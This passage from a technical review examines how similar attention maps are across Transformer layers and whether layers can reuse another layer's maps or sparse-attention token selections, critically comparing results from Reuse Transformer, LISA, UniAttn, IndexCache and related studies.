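where c is the standard deviation of a row's weights divided by their mean. If the weights vary by 58% around their mean, the formula gives 0.75, and if they vary by 73%, it gives 0.65. By contrast, two unrelated heads that each spread their weight evenly over a tenth of the patches would score only 0.10. The fall from 0.75 to 0.65 could therefore reflect slightly sharper maps, with no change in whether the layers attend to the same parts of the image.

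### Architectures that raise or lower the agreement

In a standard Transformer, each layer computes its attention logits from scratch. He, Ravula and colleagues (2020), in *RealFormer*, added the logits of the same-numbered head in the previous layer:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + previous logits)

Suppose the layer 7 head has logits of 0, 2 and 1 for "The dog barks", and the layer 8 head's own logits are 0.5, 0 and 0. The two attention rows then have a total variation similarity of 0.61. Adding the layer 7 logits to the layer 8 logits gives 0.5, 2 and 1, which raises the similarity to 0.95.

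He and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT with and without this change and compared same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers on 8,192 examples. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their maps was much lower with the change, especially in the middle layers. But the comparison favours RealFormer, which links each head to the same-numbered head in the previous layer. In the standard model, as He and colleagues point out, same-numbered heads are effectively random pairs. Comparing each head with its best match in the neighbouring layer would show how much more alike the layers are as a whole.

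RealFormer improved accuracy while making paired heads more alike. It filled in missing words with 73.94% accuracy, compared with 73.64% for a standard 24-layer BERT, and the gap grew to about one point in a 36-layer model. Re-attention also improved accuracy but made maps less alike, so the similarity of a model's maps is a poor guide to its quality.

The Differential Transformer makes maps less alike by subtracting one softmax map from another, scaling the subtracted map by a learned number, λ. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* found that the two maps within a head are very similar overall but differ more on the tokens that receive the most attention. The subtraction therefore cancels much of what they share.

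Subtracting the second map can change a similarity score greatly. Suppose two heads have the rows (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) in their first maps, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. Suppose also that the corresponding rows in their second maps are (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.1), and that λ is 0.8. Subtracting λ times each head's second-map row from its first-map row gives (0.16, 0.2, −0.08, −0.08) and (0.16, −0.08, 0.2, −0.08), which have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.

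The same study found that differential maps have higher entropy than standard ones when measured on the absolute size of their weights, so sharper maps can't explain why differential heads are less alike. The signs of the weights may be part of the reason. The correlation between differential attention and Llama's attention was much higher for absolute weights than for signed ones. Differential heads thus seem to pick out many of the same tokens as standard heads, but they can give those tokens negative weight.

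## Can a layer use another layer's map without loss?

Language models trained from the start with copied attention maps in some layers perform about as well as standard models. Copying maps between layers of an already trained model hurts performance far more, except in some late layers. Similarity between the maps explains less of either result than it seems to, because some models do nearly as well when the same layers use uniform attention or no attention.

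### Translation models with shared maps

Xiao and colleagues made translation 32% faster, with barely any change in quality, by sharing attention maps between layers. They grouped neighbouring layers with similar maps, and every layer in a group used the map of the group's lowest layer. They then retrained the model, measured the similarity again and regrouped the layers, repeating this until the groups stopped changing.

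On English-German translation, they also tried a cruder arrangement in which all six decoder layers shared one set of self-attention maps. It scored 27.58 BLEU, compared with 27.52 for the standard model.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the six layers' maps were interchangeable. In the same paper, a decoder that replaced self-attention with a plain average over the words so far scored 27.51. If uniform weights work that well, a shared map can work without resembling the maps it replaces.

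Attention to the source sentence was harder to share. When the researchers lowered the similarity threshold for this attention from 0.5 to 0.4, so that more layers shared it, the BLEU score fell from 27.69 to 26.89. Every decoder layer receives the same encoder output, so the method copies the weighted sum of values as well as the map. This extra copying accounts for about half of the speed-up from sharing this kind of attention.

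### The Reuse Transformer

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained models from scratch with map sharing built into the architecture. In their Reuse Transformer, layer 1 computes all its maps. Each of the next P layers copies K maps from the layer before, taking the most recently computed ones, and computes the rest itself. The remaining layers compute all their maps.

Suppose each layer has four heads and K is 3. Layer 1 computes maps a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. Layer 2 computes b₁ and copies a₁, a₂ and a₃. Layer 3 computes c₁ and copies b₁, a₁ and a₂.

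The researchers tested two versions, one that copies half the heads in most layers and one that copies every head in about half the layers:

| Model | Copied maps | Test | Standard | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | All heads, 6 layers | Masked words | 68.91% | 68.97% |
| BERT, 24 layers | All heads, 12 layers | Masked words | 73.76% | 73.64% |
| T5, 12 layers | All heads, 6 layers | SuperGLUE | 71.32 | 71.76 |
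| T5, 24 layers | All heads, 12 layers | SuperGLUE | 74.16 | 73.44 |
| Vision Transformer | Half the heads, 10 layers | ImageNet | 84.51% | 84.29% |
| Vision Transformer | All heads, 6 layers | ImageNet | 84.51% | 83.55% |

T5 is a Google language model with an encoder and a decoder. Each has the number of layers shown, and both reuse attention maps. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The larger T5's loss is within the variation between runs, and the smaller T5 trained 18% faster with reuse. A 26-layer BERT with reuse has as many parameters as the standard 24-layer model and reached 74.13% accuracy on masked words.

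Under the algorithm, a layer that copies every head computes no new maps, so the next layer copies the same ones again. Layers 2 to 13 of the 24-layer BERT therefore all use the maps of layer 1. The similarity measurements that motivated the design found the closest matches between adjacent layers, so they are weak support for using layer 1's maps in layer 13.

In vision also, greater similarity between maps did not mean a smaller loss from copying them. Maps were more alike across layers in the Vision Transformer than in BERT, but copying every head reduced the Vision Transformer's performance the most, by about one percentage point, compared with a variation between runs of less than 0.2 points.

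Reuse can even improve accuracy. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.3% when all four layers used layer 1's maps. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, since a more constrained model is less prone to overfitting. Such a gain could occur even if the standard model's maps were not redundant.

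### Skipping attention in the same number of layers

The most informative comparison is with the 24-layer BERT that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained without attention in 12 layers, which kept only their feed-forward networks. They also tried two other ways of choosing which layers copy:

| 24-layer BERT | Masked words | Sentence inference | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.76 | 87.97 | 91.87 | 82.41 |
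| Early layers copy layer 1 | 73.64 | 87.75 | 91.92 | 82.56 |
| Every second layer copies | 73.88 | 87.31 | 91.56 | 82.29 |
| Late layers copy | 74.07 | 87.24 | 91.55 | 81.70 |
| 12 layers skip attention | 73.40 | 87.30 | 91.65 | 81.83 |

On masked words, skipping attention lowers the score by 0.36 percentage points, while copying layer 1's maps lowers it by 0.12. The copied maps therefore contribute at most 0.24 points. Some of that difference may come from the value-output weights, which a skipped layer also lacks.

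On the other three tests, the model that skips attention does slightly better than the one whose late layers copy attention maps. It also does about as well as the model in which every second layer copies its neighbour's map, the arrangement that high similarity between adjacent layers would favour.

So a model with copied maps may train successfully for reasons other than the maps' similarity. A layer that can do without attention will probably also tolerate a copied map, whatever the map looks like. The skipping model doesn't show that attention as a whole is unnecessary, because its other 12 layers still computed maps and could learn to compensate for the missing attention.

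Transforming a copied attention output can also work better than reusing it unchanged. In *Skip-Attention* (2023), Venkataramanan, Ghodrati and colleagues trained a small Vision Transformer in which layers 3 to 8 reused an earlier layer's attention output (the mixed values, not only the map). After a short training run, the standard model reached 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while the model with plain copying reached 61.1%. Passing the copied output through a small learned function raised accuracy to 67.7%.

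That function includes a convolution, which mixes information between neighbouring image patches and so does part of what attention does. The gain therefore can't be credited to similarity between layers. For removing noise from video, however, Venkataramanan and colleagues found that copying the maps themselves from encoder to decoder worked better. Computation fell by 17%, and quality fell only from 35.24 to 35.16 decibels.

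### An error bound and its repair

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect reuse to work. Their Lemma 3 concerns a model with two layers, one head per layer, and no feed-forward non-linearity or layer normalisation. Let the rows of X be the tokens' residual streams, let A₁ and A₂ be the two layers' maps, and let W₁ and W₂ combine each layer's value and output weights. The model's output is

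Y = X + A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂ + A₂A₁XW₁W₂

The lemma uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the spectral norms of X, W₁ and W₂ are at most 1 and the norm of A₁ − A₂ is at most ε for every input, then by the lemma some model with a single shared map has an output within 2ε + ε²/2 of Y.

The proof gives the shared head the average of the two layers' query-key weights and assumes that the resulting attention map will be the average of A₁ and A₂. But averaging the query-key weights averages the logits, and softmax then makes each attention weight proportional to the square root of the product of the two original attention weights. For example, if a row is (0.8999, 0.0001, 0.1) in A₁ and (0.0001, 0.8999, 0.1) in A₂, the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), but the shared head would produce about (0.08, 0.08, 0.84), with most of its weight on a token that had a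 weight of only 0.1 in each original head.

The proof also assumes that an attention map has a spectral norm of at most 1. This is true if both the rows and the columns sum to one, but the columns of an attention map usually don't. If every token attends only to the first token, as in a perfect attention sink, multiplying the map by the vector (1, 0, …, 0), which has length 1, gives (1, 1, …, 1), which has length √n. For 1,024 tokens, the norm is 32. Even if the averaging step were correct, the main term of the bound would grow from 2ε to 33ε.

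A simpler construction avoids both errors. Let the second layer copy A₁, and leave every other weight alone. If Z = X + A₁XW₁ denotes the streams after the first layer, the standard output is Z + A₂ZW₂ and the output with copying is Z + A₁ZW₂. The difference is

E = (A₁ − A₂)ZW₂

Now measure each matrix by its maximum row sum, written ‖·‖, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The maximum row sum of a product is never larger than the product of the maximum row sums, so

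‖E‖ ≤ ‖A₁ − A₂‖ ‖ZW₂‖ = 2(1 − S) ‖ZW₂‖

where S is the lowest total variation similarity between any row of A₁ and the matching row of A₂. Every attention map has a maximum row sum of exactly 1, with or without a sink. If those of X, W₁ and W₂ are at most 1, that of Z is at most 2, and the error is at most 2‖A₁ − A₂‖ for any number of tokens. The argument also allows A₂ to depend on the changed streams that layer 2 really receives, which the original proof ignores.

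The repaired bound is true but too loose to give much reassurance at the similarities found in trained models. For a row with a similarity of 0.6, it allows an error of up to 0.8 times the size of the largest value vector after the output projection, while the head's whole output for that token can be no larger than that vector. The bound also covers only the error at the layer where the map is copied, and later layers may amplify it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained model tolerates a copied map.

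### Copying maps inside a finished model

Liao and Vargas (2024), in *Beyond KV Caching*, copied maps within blocks of consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B, without any retraining. The first layer of each block computed its own maps and the others used them. The table counts the model's 32 layers from 1:

| Block | Layers with copied maps | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.1% | 62.0% | 51.6% |
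| 28–31 | 3 | 60.6% | 61.6% | 45.3% |
| 24–27 | 3 | 59.9% | 61.9% | 45.6% |
| 20–23 | 3 | 58.3% | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 53.1% | 30.2% | 1.4% |
| 24–31 | 7 | 60.1% | 61.2% | 32.8% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, MMLU contains four-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Copying attention maps in the late layers hardly affects HellaSwag and MMLU scores but always lowers the GSM8K score. Copying in layers 16 to 19 almost eliminates the model's ability to do mathematics and brings its MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Llama 2 7B, copying within layers 4 to 7 made the model's next-word predictions collapse.

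High similarity between maps did not guarantee that copying them would work. Liao and Vargas had found that the maps of Llama 2 7B were highly similar from layer 4 to layer 31, a range that includes both the early block that failed and the late blocks that mostly worked. For Llama 3 8B, the position of the worst block suggests a partial explanation. Layer 16 gives the first token much less weight than the layers from 19 onwards do, so copying its maps forward removes part of the later layers' attention sink.

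Mu and colleagues tested the sensitivity of Llama 3 8B by altering two neighbouring layers at a time, either copying the preceding layer's attention maps or giving every token equal weight. Even copying often made performance collapse in early layers, but equal weighting often made little difference in deep layers.

The number of layers that needed their own maps to keep 90% of the original score depended on the task. For questions about everyday physics, only the early layers needed them. For MMLU it was the first half of the layers, and for GSM8K it was most of them. Mu and colleagues attribute the differences to the difficulty of the tasks.

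They also conclude that early layers are vulnerable to small deviations in attention weights, but the deviations in this test were not always small. The test copied maps without matching heads first, so each head effectively received a random head's map. The earliest pair, layers 3 and 4, presumably received the maps of layer 2, which attends to quite different tokens. The collapse shows that early layers need suitable maps, but not how precise those maps must be.

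If a deep layer also works with uniform weights, its success with a copied map is not evidence that the two layers' maps are interchangeable. The falling mathematics scores in the table also suggest that many deep layers cannot be altered at once without loss, even if copying works for each pair separately.

Mu and colleagues' main test altered 17 layers of Llama 3 8B together (layers 5, 6 and 17 to 31). With directly copied maps, the model kept 46.67% of its original performance, averaged over 12 benchmarks. This average overstates how much ability the model kept, because eight of the benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes-no tests. A model that guessed on those and failed the other four completely would keep about 32%. On GSM8K, the score fell from 51.7% to 1.7%.

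The choice of layers probably matters a lot. If each altered layer copied the one before it, layers 17 to 19 all received the maps of layer 16. Liao and Vargas made only that change and got almost the same GSM8K score as when 17 layers were altered. The 17-layer result may therefore reflect a few sensitive layers more than a general loss from sharing maps.

### Head alignment and a low-rank correction

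Mu and colleagues then developed LISA, which replaces standard attention by adjusting the previous layer's attention logits. With LISA in the same 17 layers, Llama 3 8B kept 96.77% of its performance.

The first adjustment aligns the heads. For each pair of tokens, the previous layer has 32 logits, one per head. A small feed-forward network maps these to 32 new logits for the current layer. It can reorder them, so that head 3 receives the logits that head 1 had, or blend several heads.

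The second adjustment is a low-rank correction that supplies what the previous layer's logits lack. The current layer computes its own queries and keys, with 20 numbers each instead of 128, and their dot products give the correction. The network takes the correction and the previous logits as input, and softmax turns the network's output into an attention map.

Only these added parts are trained, on 4.2 billion tokens, and they make up 0.7% of the model's parameters. The training objective rewards both correct next-token predictions and logits close to those of the original model.

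To separate the effects of the two parts, Mu and colleagues tested them individually in 21 layers, with a shorter training run:

| Llama 3 8B | Everyday physics | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.7% | 65.2% | 51.7% |
| Direct copying | 56.9% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Alignment only | 77.5% | 46.5% | 8.0% |
| Correction only | 53.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Both | 80.1% | 56.8% | 26.8% |

The correction is useless if the heads are in the wrong order. Aligning the heads is enough to restore most of the performance on easy questions, which suggests that the previous layer's logits contain much of what a layer needs for them. Mathematics also requires the correction, and even with both alignment and correction, the score is only about half the original.

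LISA is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than its 96.77% suggests. Each altered layer still computes logits from its own residual stream, and the network can blend heads in ways no single copied map could reproduce. The result shows that a layer can work with about a sixth of its usual query and key width if it also receives its neighbour's logits.

Direct copying still reduced performance after some retraining. Mu and colleagues trained a direct-copying version with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights, using as many trainable parameters and as much data as for LISA. This version kept 67.83% of the original performance and scored 25.9% on GSM8K, compared with 45.9% for LISA.

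Mu and colleagues also trained a 164-million-parameter model from scratch, with direct copying in 8 of its 12 layers. It averaged 43.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.4% for a standard model. They call this lossless, but guessing would average 37.5%, and on some of the benchmarks neither model did much better than chance. Scores this close to chance are a poor way to detect damage from copying.

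Moving a whole head is an alternative to copying its map. In *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, Druzhinin (2026) tested this on SegFormer-B5, a vision model trained to mark the people in an image. Druzhinin gathered 120 heads from 40 layers into 20 of those layers. Each head moved by at most four layers and kept its own query, key, value and output weights. After further training, the average overlap between the marked and true regions was 0.9607, compared with 0.9604 for a similarly trained model with the heads in their original places.

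The heads also had to keep their original preprocessing, which rescales the residual stream and shrinks the grid of image patches. Using the new layer's preprocessing instead caused large losses. Many heads can thus still be useful when they read the stream of a nearby layer, as one would expect if the stream changes slowly between layers. Since each head still computes its own map, this doesn't show that one head can use another's.

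### Retraining a finished model with copied maps

Between training from scratch and altering a finished model, there is the option of introducing copied maps when a model undergoes further training for a particular use. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UniAttn*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the top 16 layers into blocks of four, so that 12 layers used copied maps, and gave each of these layers a learned matrix that adds a linear function of the token's own stream to the output. They then trained the whole model on medical text:

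| Llama 3.1 8B | Average on three medical tests |
|---|---|
| Before medical training | 63.6% |
| Trained, standard attention | 65.9% |
| Trained, copied maps and linear correction | 65.4% |
| Trained, copied maps only | 63.8% |
| Trained, 12 layers skip attention | 62.6% |

This repeats the BERT comparison in a much larger and more recent model. Using copied maps in 12 layers is 1.2 percentage points better than using no attention in those layers, and adding the linear correction gains another 1.6. Most of the 2.8-point advantage therefore comes from the correction, which doesn't move information between tokens, rather than from the copied maps.

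In Llama 2 7B, skipping attention lowered the score even less, from 57.8% with standard attention to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on two tests of general knowledge and social reasoning when 12 layers skipped attention than when every layer computed it.

Xiong and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how much the similarity of the maps mattered. Choosing the blocks by the similarity of the layers' maps gave a medical average of 65.2%, no better than with fixed blocks. When they kept the number of copying layers at 12 but varied the block size from 2 to 13, accuracy hardly changed, even though in the largest block all 12 layers copied the maps of a single layer below them. With smaller blocks, the copying extends further down the model, where layers are more sensitive, and this may have cancelled the benefit of copying from a closer layer.

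Further training does not always repair the damage. Liao and Vargas copied attention maps into seven late layers of Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned the model on instructions. It matched a standard model with the same fine-tuning on MMLU, at about 37%. On the GSM8K math problems, however, fine-tuning raised its score only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while the fine-tuned standard model scored 14.4%.

*EchoAtt* (2024) shares attention maps within blocks of similar inner layers, uses distillation to train the model to imitate the original, and reports a minimal effect on performance. *Kascade*, by contrast, found that sharing full attention weights across layers lowered accuracy, and instead reuses only the choice of which tokens to attend to.

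## Do layers pick the same tokens even when their weights differ?

Neighbouring layers often select many of the same tokens from a long text, even when they weight those tokens differently. In the models measured so far, they share from a little over a third to nearly all of their selected tokens. Many layers can reuse an earlier layer's selection with little loss, but the size of the overlap poorly predicts which layers can.

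### Selecting before attending

Because most attention weights in a very long text are tiny, many current models select k tokens for each query and compute attention only over those. A widely used design is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the main change to the architecture in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each layer has a small extra module, the indexer, which gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

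I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The qⱼ are the indexer's own queries, kₛ is its key for token s, and the weights wⱼ come from the current token. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its heads compute softmax over only those tokens. During training, the indexer learns to approximate the layer's attention summed over heads.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the indexer took 26% of a layer's attention time at 4,000 tokens and 90% at about a million. If several layers could share one selection, most of that work would disappear.

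### Overlap, recovered mass and chance

Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that two layers both select, divided by k. Recovered attention mass also takes the weights into account. It is the weight that the later layer gives to the earlier layer's selection, divided by the weight that it gives to its own top k. With k = 2, the two measures can disagree:

| Earlier layer's row | Later layer's row | Total variation similarity | Top-2 overlap | Recovered mass |
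|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.08, 0.90, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.90, 0.01, 0.08, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| (0.01, 0.90, 0.08, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

In the first pair, the two layers give the most weight to different tokens but select the same two. The other pairs have the same amount of overlap as each other, but in the last one the earlier layer doesn't select the token that gets 90% of the later layer's weight.

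Some studies report the Jaccard overlap J, which is the number of tokens that both layers select divided by the number that either selects. This corresponds to a top-k overlap of 2J/(1 + J), so a Jaccard overlap of 0.42 means that the layers share 59% of their selections. If J is an average, the formula gives an upper limit on the average top-k overlap.

If two layers each selected k of L tokens at random, their expected overlap would be k/L, because each token in one selection would have a k/L chance of being in the other. For k = 2,048, that is about 1% in a text of 200,000 tokens but 50% in a text of 4,096. A random selection also captures k/L of the later layer's weight on average, and its recovered mass is slightly higher because the top k tokens never hold quite all the weight.

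Position alone can raise recovered mass far above this level. In a LongCat model reading 8,192 tokens, Zan and colleagues found that the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024 held about 83% of the attention. Any two layers that select the attention sinks at the start and the recent tokens will therefore recover most of each other's mass, regardless of the text's content.

### How much neighbouring layers agree

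*Kascade* measured recovered mass in Llama 3.1 8B with k = 256 and found that most pairs of nearby layers scored above 0.98. High scores are easier to reach on short texts, and these averaged 2,300 tokens, but a random selection would have scored only about 0.12.

These scores use attention averaged over heads. When all heads share the same selection of tokens, the score is the average of what the heads capture, so averaging doesn't create agreement as it can when whole maps are compared. But it can hide a loss in a single head. If 31 of a layer's 32 heads lost nothing, the last could lose more than half of its weight and the score would still be 0.98.

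*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reported that adjacent layers of a 30-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek Sparse Attention shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Chance explains very little of this overlap. With texts of 200,000 tokens and k = 2,048, the overlap expected by chance is 1% for the last token and about 6% averaged over all positions. The average is higher because early tokens have fewer predecessors to choose from. Early and late layers shared at most 40% of their tokens.

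Later studies found less agreement in other models:

| Model | Context in tokens | Overlap of adjacent layers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model (Bai and colleagues) | 200,000 | 70–100% | 1–6% |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 6,000–8,000 | 57% | about 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16,000–128,000 | up to 59% | 2–13% |
| GLM-5 | 16,000–128,000 | up to 41% | 2–13% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32,000 | up to 36–63% | 2–6% |

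The LongCat figure comes from Zan and colleagues, and its chance level assumes k = 2,048, the value they use elsewhere. In *Multi-layer Indexer*, Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026) measured DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5. They write that adjacent layers select "nearly the same tokens", which seems too strong for Jaccard overlaps of 0.42 and 0.26. The last row is from *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers*, in which Dai, Quan and Taha (2026) added indexers to a model trained only with full attention.

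All of these overlaps are well above chance. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, they stayed almost constant as the context grew eightfold, even though the overlap expected by chance fell by the same factor. The agreement therefore isn't a side effect of selecting a large share of a short text.

Two layers' selections can overlap only modestly and still capture most of the same attention. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, an adjacent layer's selection captured 93.2% of a layer's attention weight, although the two selections shared only 57% of their tokens. Results from Qwen3-4B in *Prism Attention* (2026) offer a likely explanation. When a layer reused an earlier layer's top 128 tokens, most of the tokens it missed were in a moderately larger set of that earlier layer's candidates. Tokens near the cut-off probably have small and similar weights, so slight changes swap them in and out with little effect on the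 total weight captured.

The reused selection's 93.2% is less impressive given that a fixed set of sinks and recent tokens scores 83%. Under the chance correction used for whole maps, with 83% as the baseline, the reused selection gets 60% of the way to a perfect score. The fixed set also has only about half as many tokens, so the gap would be smaller if the two sets were the same size.

### Which layers can do without an indexer

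Bai and colleagues removed indexers from their 47-layer model without retraining it. Each layer without an indexer reused the tokens selected by the nearest earlier layer that still had one. They compared keeping evenly spaced indexers with choosing which to keep by greedy search. The search starts with every indexer in place, tests the removal of each one separately, and removes the one whose absence harms next-token prediction least. It repeats this until it reaches the target number of indexers.

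| Indexers kept | Evenly spaced | Chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| 1/2 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| 1/4 | 43.0 | 49.9 |
| 1/8 | 35.3 | 46.1 |

The scores are averages over five long-context benchmarks. With the searched pattern, removing three quarters of the indexers barely lowered the model's score and cut the time to process a 200,000-token prompt from 19.5 seconds to 10.7. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, removing three quarters lowered scores by less than a point, even when the remaining indexers were evenly spaced.

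They had first tried to choose the layers by similarity. For every pair of layers, they ran the later layer with the earlier layer's selected tokens and took the cosine similarity between its new attention output and its usual one. They then found the pattern with the highest total similarity. On three long-context tests with half the indexers kept, this pattern averaged 49.8, compared with 50.7 for even spacing and 54.0 for the original model.

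Similarity therefore did not predict which selections could replace each other, even though it measured the effect of the replacement on the layer's own output. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reused selection may miss a few critical tokens, and that these small errors accumulate in later layers. The search avoids this problem by measuring the loss at the end of the model.

*Kascade* also picks its layers by similarity, with better results, but it scores similarity more strictly. It counts only the token with the lowest similarity in each prompt, and it gives more weight to layers where attention changes the residual stream most.

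The size of the overlap does not predict how much performance different models lose when indexers are removed, either. GLM-5's adjacent layers share at most 41% of their selections. When Bai and colleagues kept a quarter of its indexers, its long-context average fell from 78.4 to 78.0 if a search chose which ones to keep, and to 72.7 if they were evenly spaced. With even spacing, the 30B model lost more than GLM-5, although its adjacent layers share at least 70%.

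Bai and colleagues removed the need for a search by training each remaining indexer to match the average attention of all the layers it served, and letting the rest of the model adapt. A model with a quarter of the indexers, evenly spaced, had a long-context average of 50.6, compared with 51.0 for a model with all of them. This agreement comes partly from the training, so it is weaker evidence of what the layers would have selected on their own.

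Some models are now built to share token selection across layers. Tan and colleagues list GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, in which each group of four sparse-attention layers shares an indexer. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), many layers share both a single selection and one store of keys and values.

Next-token prediction tests can also understate the harm from reusing token selections across layers. Dai and colleagues kept indexers in 8 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 27 layers and had the other layers reuse their selections. A placement tuned partly on prediction loss raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%, while even spacing raised it by 6.5%. But on three retrieval tasks not used in the tuning, both placements lost 7 to 29 points.

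### The collapse at very low retention

Dilbaz and colleagues tested a milder form of reuse, in which every layer keeps its indexer but attends to the tokens that the previous layer selected. Each indexer selects tokens for the next layer, so it can run at the same time as its own layer's attention. Scores on RULER, a set of long-context retrieval tests, fell 2.1% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and rose 2.3% in GLM-5, even though adjacent layers shared at most 59% and 41% of their selected tokens, respectively.

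They then removed evenly spaced indexers until the models failed. Needle retrieval, which tests whether a model can find numbers hidden in a long text, failed abruptly:

| Model | Indexers kept | Needle retrieval | RULER | Needle retrieval, indexers retrained | RULER, indexers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | All | 1.00 | 0.94 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 1/8 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GLM-5 | 1/16 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
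| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1/16 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1/32 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

At 1/32, DeepSeek-V3.2 had only two indexers for 61 layers. The retraining lasted 300 steps and changed only the remaining indexers, about 0.5% of the parameters. Each learned to imitate the original indexers of all the layers it served.

The recovery in GLM-5 suggests that one set of 2,048 tokens could serve up to 16 consecutive layers fairly well, provided that the indexer had learned to choose for all of them. The most important tokens may still have differed from layer to layer. Finding a hidden number may take only a few dozen tokens, so a set of 2,048 has room for those of many layers.

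The test was also easier than it looks, because layers copied selections only while generating the answer. Copying while reading the prompt damaged the model's encoding of long texts when few indexers remained, so layers made their own selections at that stage.

### Letting each layer choose for itself

In *LatentIndex*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) let layers share information about earlier tokens but select among those tokens separately. They divided the layers into groups of four. The first layer in each group compresses each token's residual stream into a short vector and stores it. Every layer in the group then converts these vectors into indexer keys with its own matrix, scores them with its own queries and selects its own 2,048 tokens. They fitted the matrices by regression and left the model's original weights unchanged.

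For comparison, they also had the other three layers copy the first layer's selection. Their version of recovered mass compares the selection with each head's own best 2,048 tokens and then averages over heads:

| Model and context | Measure | Separate indexers | Copied selection | LatentIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 4K | Recovered mass | 99.33% | 98.86% | 99.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 128K | Recovered mass | 90.00% | 85.06% | 88.34% |
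| GLM-5, 128K | Recovered mass | 94.30% | 91.55% | 93.12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 128K | RULER | 94.30 | 93.59 | 94.22 |
| GLM-5, 128K | RULER | 96.74 | 90.15 | 96.81 |

At 4K tokens, each selection contains half the text, so the near-perfect scores there reveal little. The loss from copying becomes visible as the context grows. At 128K in DeepSeek-V3.2, the three layers that copied lost an average of 6.69 percentage points of recovered mass compared with their own selections. With LatentIndex they lost 1.81 points, even though it built their keys from the first layer's streams. Most of the loss therefore came from forcing the layers to use the same tokens, rather than from out-of-date information about those tokens. Neighbouring layers can select different tokens even when the information they receive is nearly the same.

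Even recovered attention mass does not reliably predict performance. With copied selections, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more attention mass than GLM-5, but its RULER score fell by only 0.7 points, while GLM-5's fell by 6.6. Dilbaz and colleagues found no such loss in GLM-5 with a quarter of the indexers. This may be because their average also includes shorter contexts and their models did not copy selections while processing the prompt.

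### Shared tokens, separate weights

A layer that reuses another layer's token selection still computes its own weights over the selected tokens, so its attention map changes less than if it copied the whole map. Suppose a head normally puts a fraction m of its weight on the selected tokens. Applying softmax to those tokens alone divides each of their weights by m and sets the rest to zero. The total variation similarity between the old and new rows is the sum of the smaller weight at each token. For selected tokens the smaller weight is the old one, and for the rest it is zero, so the similarity is exactly m.

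In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the tokens selected by a neighbouring layer capture 93.2% of all the attention weight, so rows restricted to those tokens have an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals. By comparison, the best-matched heads in neighbouring layers of the 24-layer BERT overlap by only about 0.65 on average. The similarity can't be calculated directly for LatentIndex's copied selections, because their scores are relative to each head's best 2,048 tokens rather than to all the weight.

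Results in Llama models fit this account. Llama 3 8B could hardly do school mathematics after Liao and Vargas copied whole maps from layer 16 into the next three layers. *Kascade* used a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, in which layers 16 to 32 all took their tokens from layer 15. Each attended to 10% of the context:

| Selection method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 50.4% |
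| *Kascade*, heads matched between layers | 47.9% |
| *Kascade*, one selection for all heads | 41.3% |
| First four tokens and the most recent 30% | 0% |

AIME is a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The late layers could share token choices far more safely than attention weights, though the two experiments also used different models, tests and ways of matching heads.

The last row of the table is a control that selects tokens only by position. It fails completely, so the borrowed selections must contain tokens that the model needs. A similar control undermined some of the evidence for sharing whole maps, because models did nearly as well with no attention in the same layers. The control here is inexact because it restricts every layer, and a closer one would apply the positional selection only in the layers that borrow.

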